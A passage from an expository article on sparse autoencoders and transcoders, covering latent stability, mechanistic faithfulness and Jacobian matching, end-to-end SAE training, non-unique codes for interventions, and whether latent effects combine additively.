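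Song and colleagues are more optimistic. With suitable training choices, their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched directions. This average isn't directly comparable with the 30% figure, which is a share above a cutoff. If every matched pair had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 but the share above 0.7 would be zero.

Retraining an SAE from a different random initialization is an easy way to find out which latents depend on the initialization, and claims about individual latents should rest on those that recur. A latent that recurs can still be wrong, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because two SAEs trained on the same text can have the same error.

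### The same output by a different route

One such mistake comes from repetition in the training data. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, uses it to explain what Olah calls mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether a replacement for part of a network works in the same way as the original. Olah focuses mainly on transcoders because they replace a computation, whereas an SAE only describes its result. Different algorithms can sort the same list, and a transcoder could likewise produce the right outputs by the wrong method.

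In the toy model, the original layer takes the absolute value of each number it receives, which two ReLU units per number can do:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data, and the transcoder learned an extra latent that responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The original layer has no such unit, but the extra latent lowers the sparsity penalty because the transcoder can handle p with one active latent instead of three.

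Suppose the extra latent is the only one active near p, and its strength is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p its strength is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) for the first three numbers. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because the one active latent changes all three outputs together.

The Jacobian shows this without any change to the input. For the first three numbers at p, the original layer's Jacobian is

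| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

whereas all nine entries of the transcoder's are 1. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full matrices for a large model would take a lot of computation, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives an estimate of the penalty. In the toy model, the penalty removed the false latent and distorted the others only slightly.

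A metamer test could also catch this particular error. The inputs (1, 1, 1) and (0.9, 1.1, 1) both add up to 3, so they have the same code as long as no other latent activates, but the original layer gives different outputs for them. The second input never occurs in the training data, so a researcher who used only inputs from that data would find nothing wrong at p. This is one reason to keep artificial states in the test despite the doubts about them.

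Matching Jacobians has limits too. The transcoder can exploit the Jacobian penalty by using latents that have large weights but are barely active, since these affect the Jacobian more than they affect the sparsity penalty. Olah also doesn't expect a good transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian perfectly, because if a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian will include traces of the other features those neurons help to represent.

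Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made the comparison for real transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original component's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents whose weights closely copied a single neuron of the original. These latents alone scored about as well as the whole transcoder, while the rest scored about 0.05. With one training method, many of the remaining latents stayed close to their random starting weights.

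This suggests that many transcoder latents describe patterns in the data rather than steps in the component's calculation. But copies of neurons tend to score higher on this measure, because the original Jacobian is itself a sum of contributions from individual neurons. A latent that correctly combined a feature spread over many neurons would score lower, for the reason Olah gives. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared only the effects of very small changes, so their comparison doesn't show whether larger interventions would give the same result.

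### Training an SAE to pass

Output-based tests are most informative about SAEs that weren't trained to preserve the model's outputs. Ordinary SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, so we learn something if the model behaves the same when it runs on their reconstructions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes from the reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty. This objective doesn't require these end-to-end SAEs to reconstruct the activation.

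At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents to keep the rise in next-token loss to about 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE needed only 28. Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use many of their latents on patterns that hardly affect the model's predictions, which is a good reason to train on the output.

With the end-to-end SAE, activations at later layers were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE, so the model was computing similar predictions in a different way. The end-to-end latents also varied a lot between random starts, whereas the ordinary ones, which used ReLU, were fairly stable. Evidently, many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions.

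The copying network from the discussion of dormant pathways shows how this can happen. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. An end-to-end SAE could reconstruct the activation as (0, x/2, 0), which gives the correct output, 2 × x/2 = x. If the SAE's code records x, the SAE also passes a metamer test on all activations that inputs can produce. Yet its reconstruction produces the output entirely through the second unit, which is always 0 in the original network.

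Matching outputs is weaker evidence for an SAE that was trained to match them. Braun and colleagues raise this objection and reply that a good explanation should account for the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. As a partial remedy, they also train a third kind of SAE to match the activations at all later layers as well as the predictions. It needed 37 active latents for a slightly smaller rise in loss, its later activations were about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE's, and its latents were stable across random starts.

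A metamer test can compare a matched pair at several later layers instead of only at the output. This comparison becomes less informative once an SAE has been trained on it, so some measure, such as the Jacobian or the effect of changing single latents, should always stay out of training. Better predictions also don't guarantee more interpretable latents. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* found that fine-tuning SAEs on KL divergence had mixed effects on interpretability scores, depending on the SAE design and the task.

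### Several codes for one activation

The same dictionary can often reconstruct an activation from codes other than the one the encoder computes. For example, if three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the codes (3, 4, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (1.5, 2, 2.5) all reconstruct the activation (3, 4) perfectly. Removing the third latent would change nothing under the first code, reduce the activation to zero under the second and halve it under the third.

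*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the question of whether the data determine the dictionary from the question of whether a given dictionary determines the code. A metamer test resolves neither question, because it takes the encoder's code as given and checks only whether that code is complete.

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* measures how much the choice of code matters in practice. Its main experiments use pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. For a small group of latents, the researchers replaced the strengths in one sentence with those from the other and added the decoded difference to the activation. They counted a transfer if the model then gave the other sentence's verb ("is" or "are") a higher probability than the original verb. They repeated this with refitted codes. These used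 only latents the encoder had activated, and they reconstructed the activation at least as accurately as the encoder's code did.

A different code can produce a stronger or weaker change, so the researchers rescaled the changes before comparing them. On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's code produced 175 transfers:

| Refitted change scaled to match | Transfers lost | Transfers gained | Average difference in effect |
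|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the encoder's change | 11 | 1 | 0.181 |
| Its KL divergence from the original predictions | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |

The effect is the shift in the model's relative preference for the two verbs, measured in logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities). Matching the KL divergence looks much better, but it uses the model's predictions on the input under test, including its probabilities for "is" and "are". Leaving those two words out of the calculation resulted in 2 fewer transfers. The researchers therefore treat this kind of matching as a diagnostic.

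Refitting is also a mild test. When the researchers deliberately searched Gemma 2 9B for codes that reconstructed as well as the encoder's but changed the activation by the same length in a different direction, the two codes gave different results for 77 of 478 transfers. Matching the KL divergence reduced the number to 8. The paper doesn't treat agreement with the encoder as a standard of faithfulness, since the encoder's code could be the worse one. But if a conclusion about a latent changes when an equally accurate code replaces the encoder's, the conclusion depends on the encoder as well as on the model. Anyone making claims about single latents should repeat the intervention with at least one alternative code.

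### Combining latents

Even a sufficient code may determine the network's output in a very complicated way. But people who use SAEs usually measure what each latent does and expect the effects to add up.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this hope in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents and kept everything else in the activation fixed, including the reconstruction error. They then fitted a formula that predicts the model's behaviour by adding up one effect per latent. Their main measure is the share of variation in behaviour that this formula fails to explain.

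For example, suppose a behaviour scores 0 when neither of two latents is present, 1 when only one is present, and 3 when both are. The best additive formula leaves about 5% of the variation unexplained, and adding a term for the pair reduces this to zero.

The experiment also directly tests the rotation example. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same subspace. The additive formula had a smaller error with the SAE's own latents than with the mixtures in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. For choosing the right verb form in Mistral-7B, the error was about 2% with the latents and 12% with the mixtures. So the latents are better axes than random ones, which no metamer test could have established. They may not be the best axes, though, since random mixtures of 16 latents are an easy baseline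 to beat and a soft-frozen SAE would be a harder one.

Reconstruction quality hardly predicted how well the effects of removing latents would add up. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B and counted how often the additive formula wrongly predicted whether removing a set of latents would raise or lower the behaviour. For the three behaviours they tested, the correlation between these errors and the SAE's unexplained variance was between −0.11 and −0.01. The correlation between the errors and the share of variation that the formula missed was between 0.27 and 0.43, although some of that correlation is built in because both measure how well the same formula fits.

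Effects added up much less well when the researchers inserted latents instead of removing them. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left about 64% of the variation in the results unexplained, and a formula with terms for pairs still left 39% unexplained. Someone who plans to steer a model with several latents at once therefore has to test the combinations, even if the code is complete and the effect of each latent is known.
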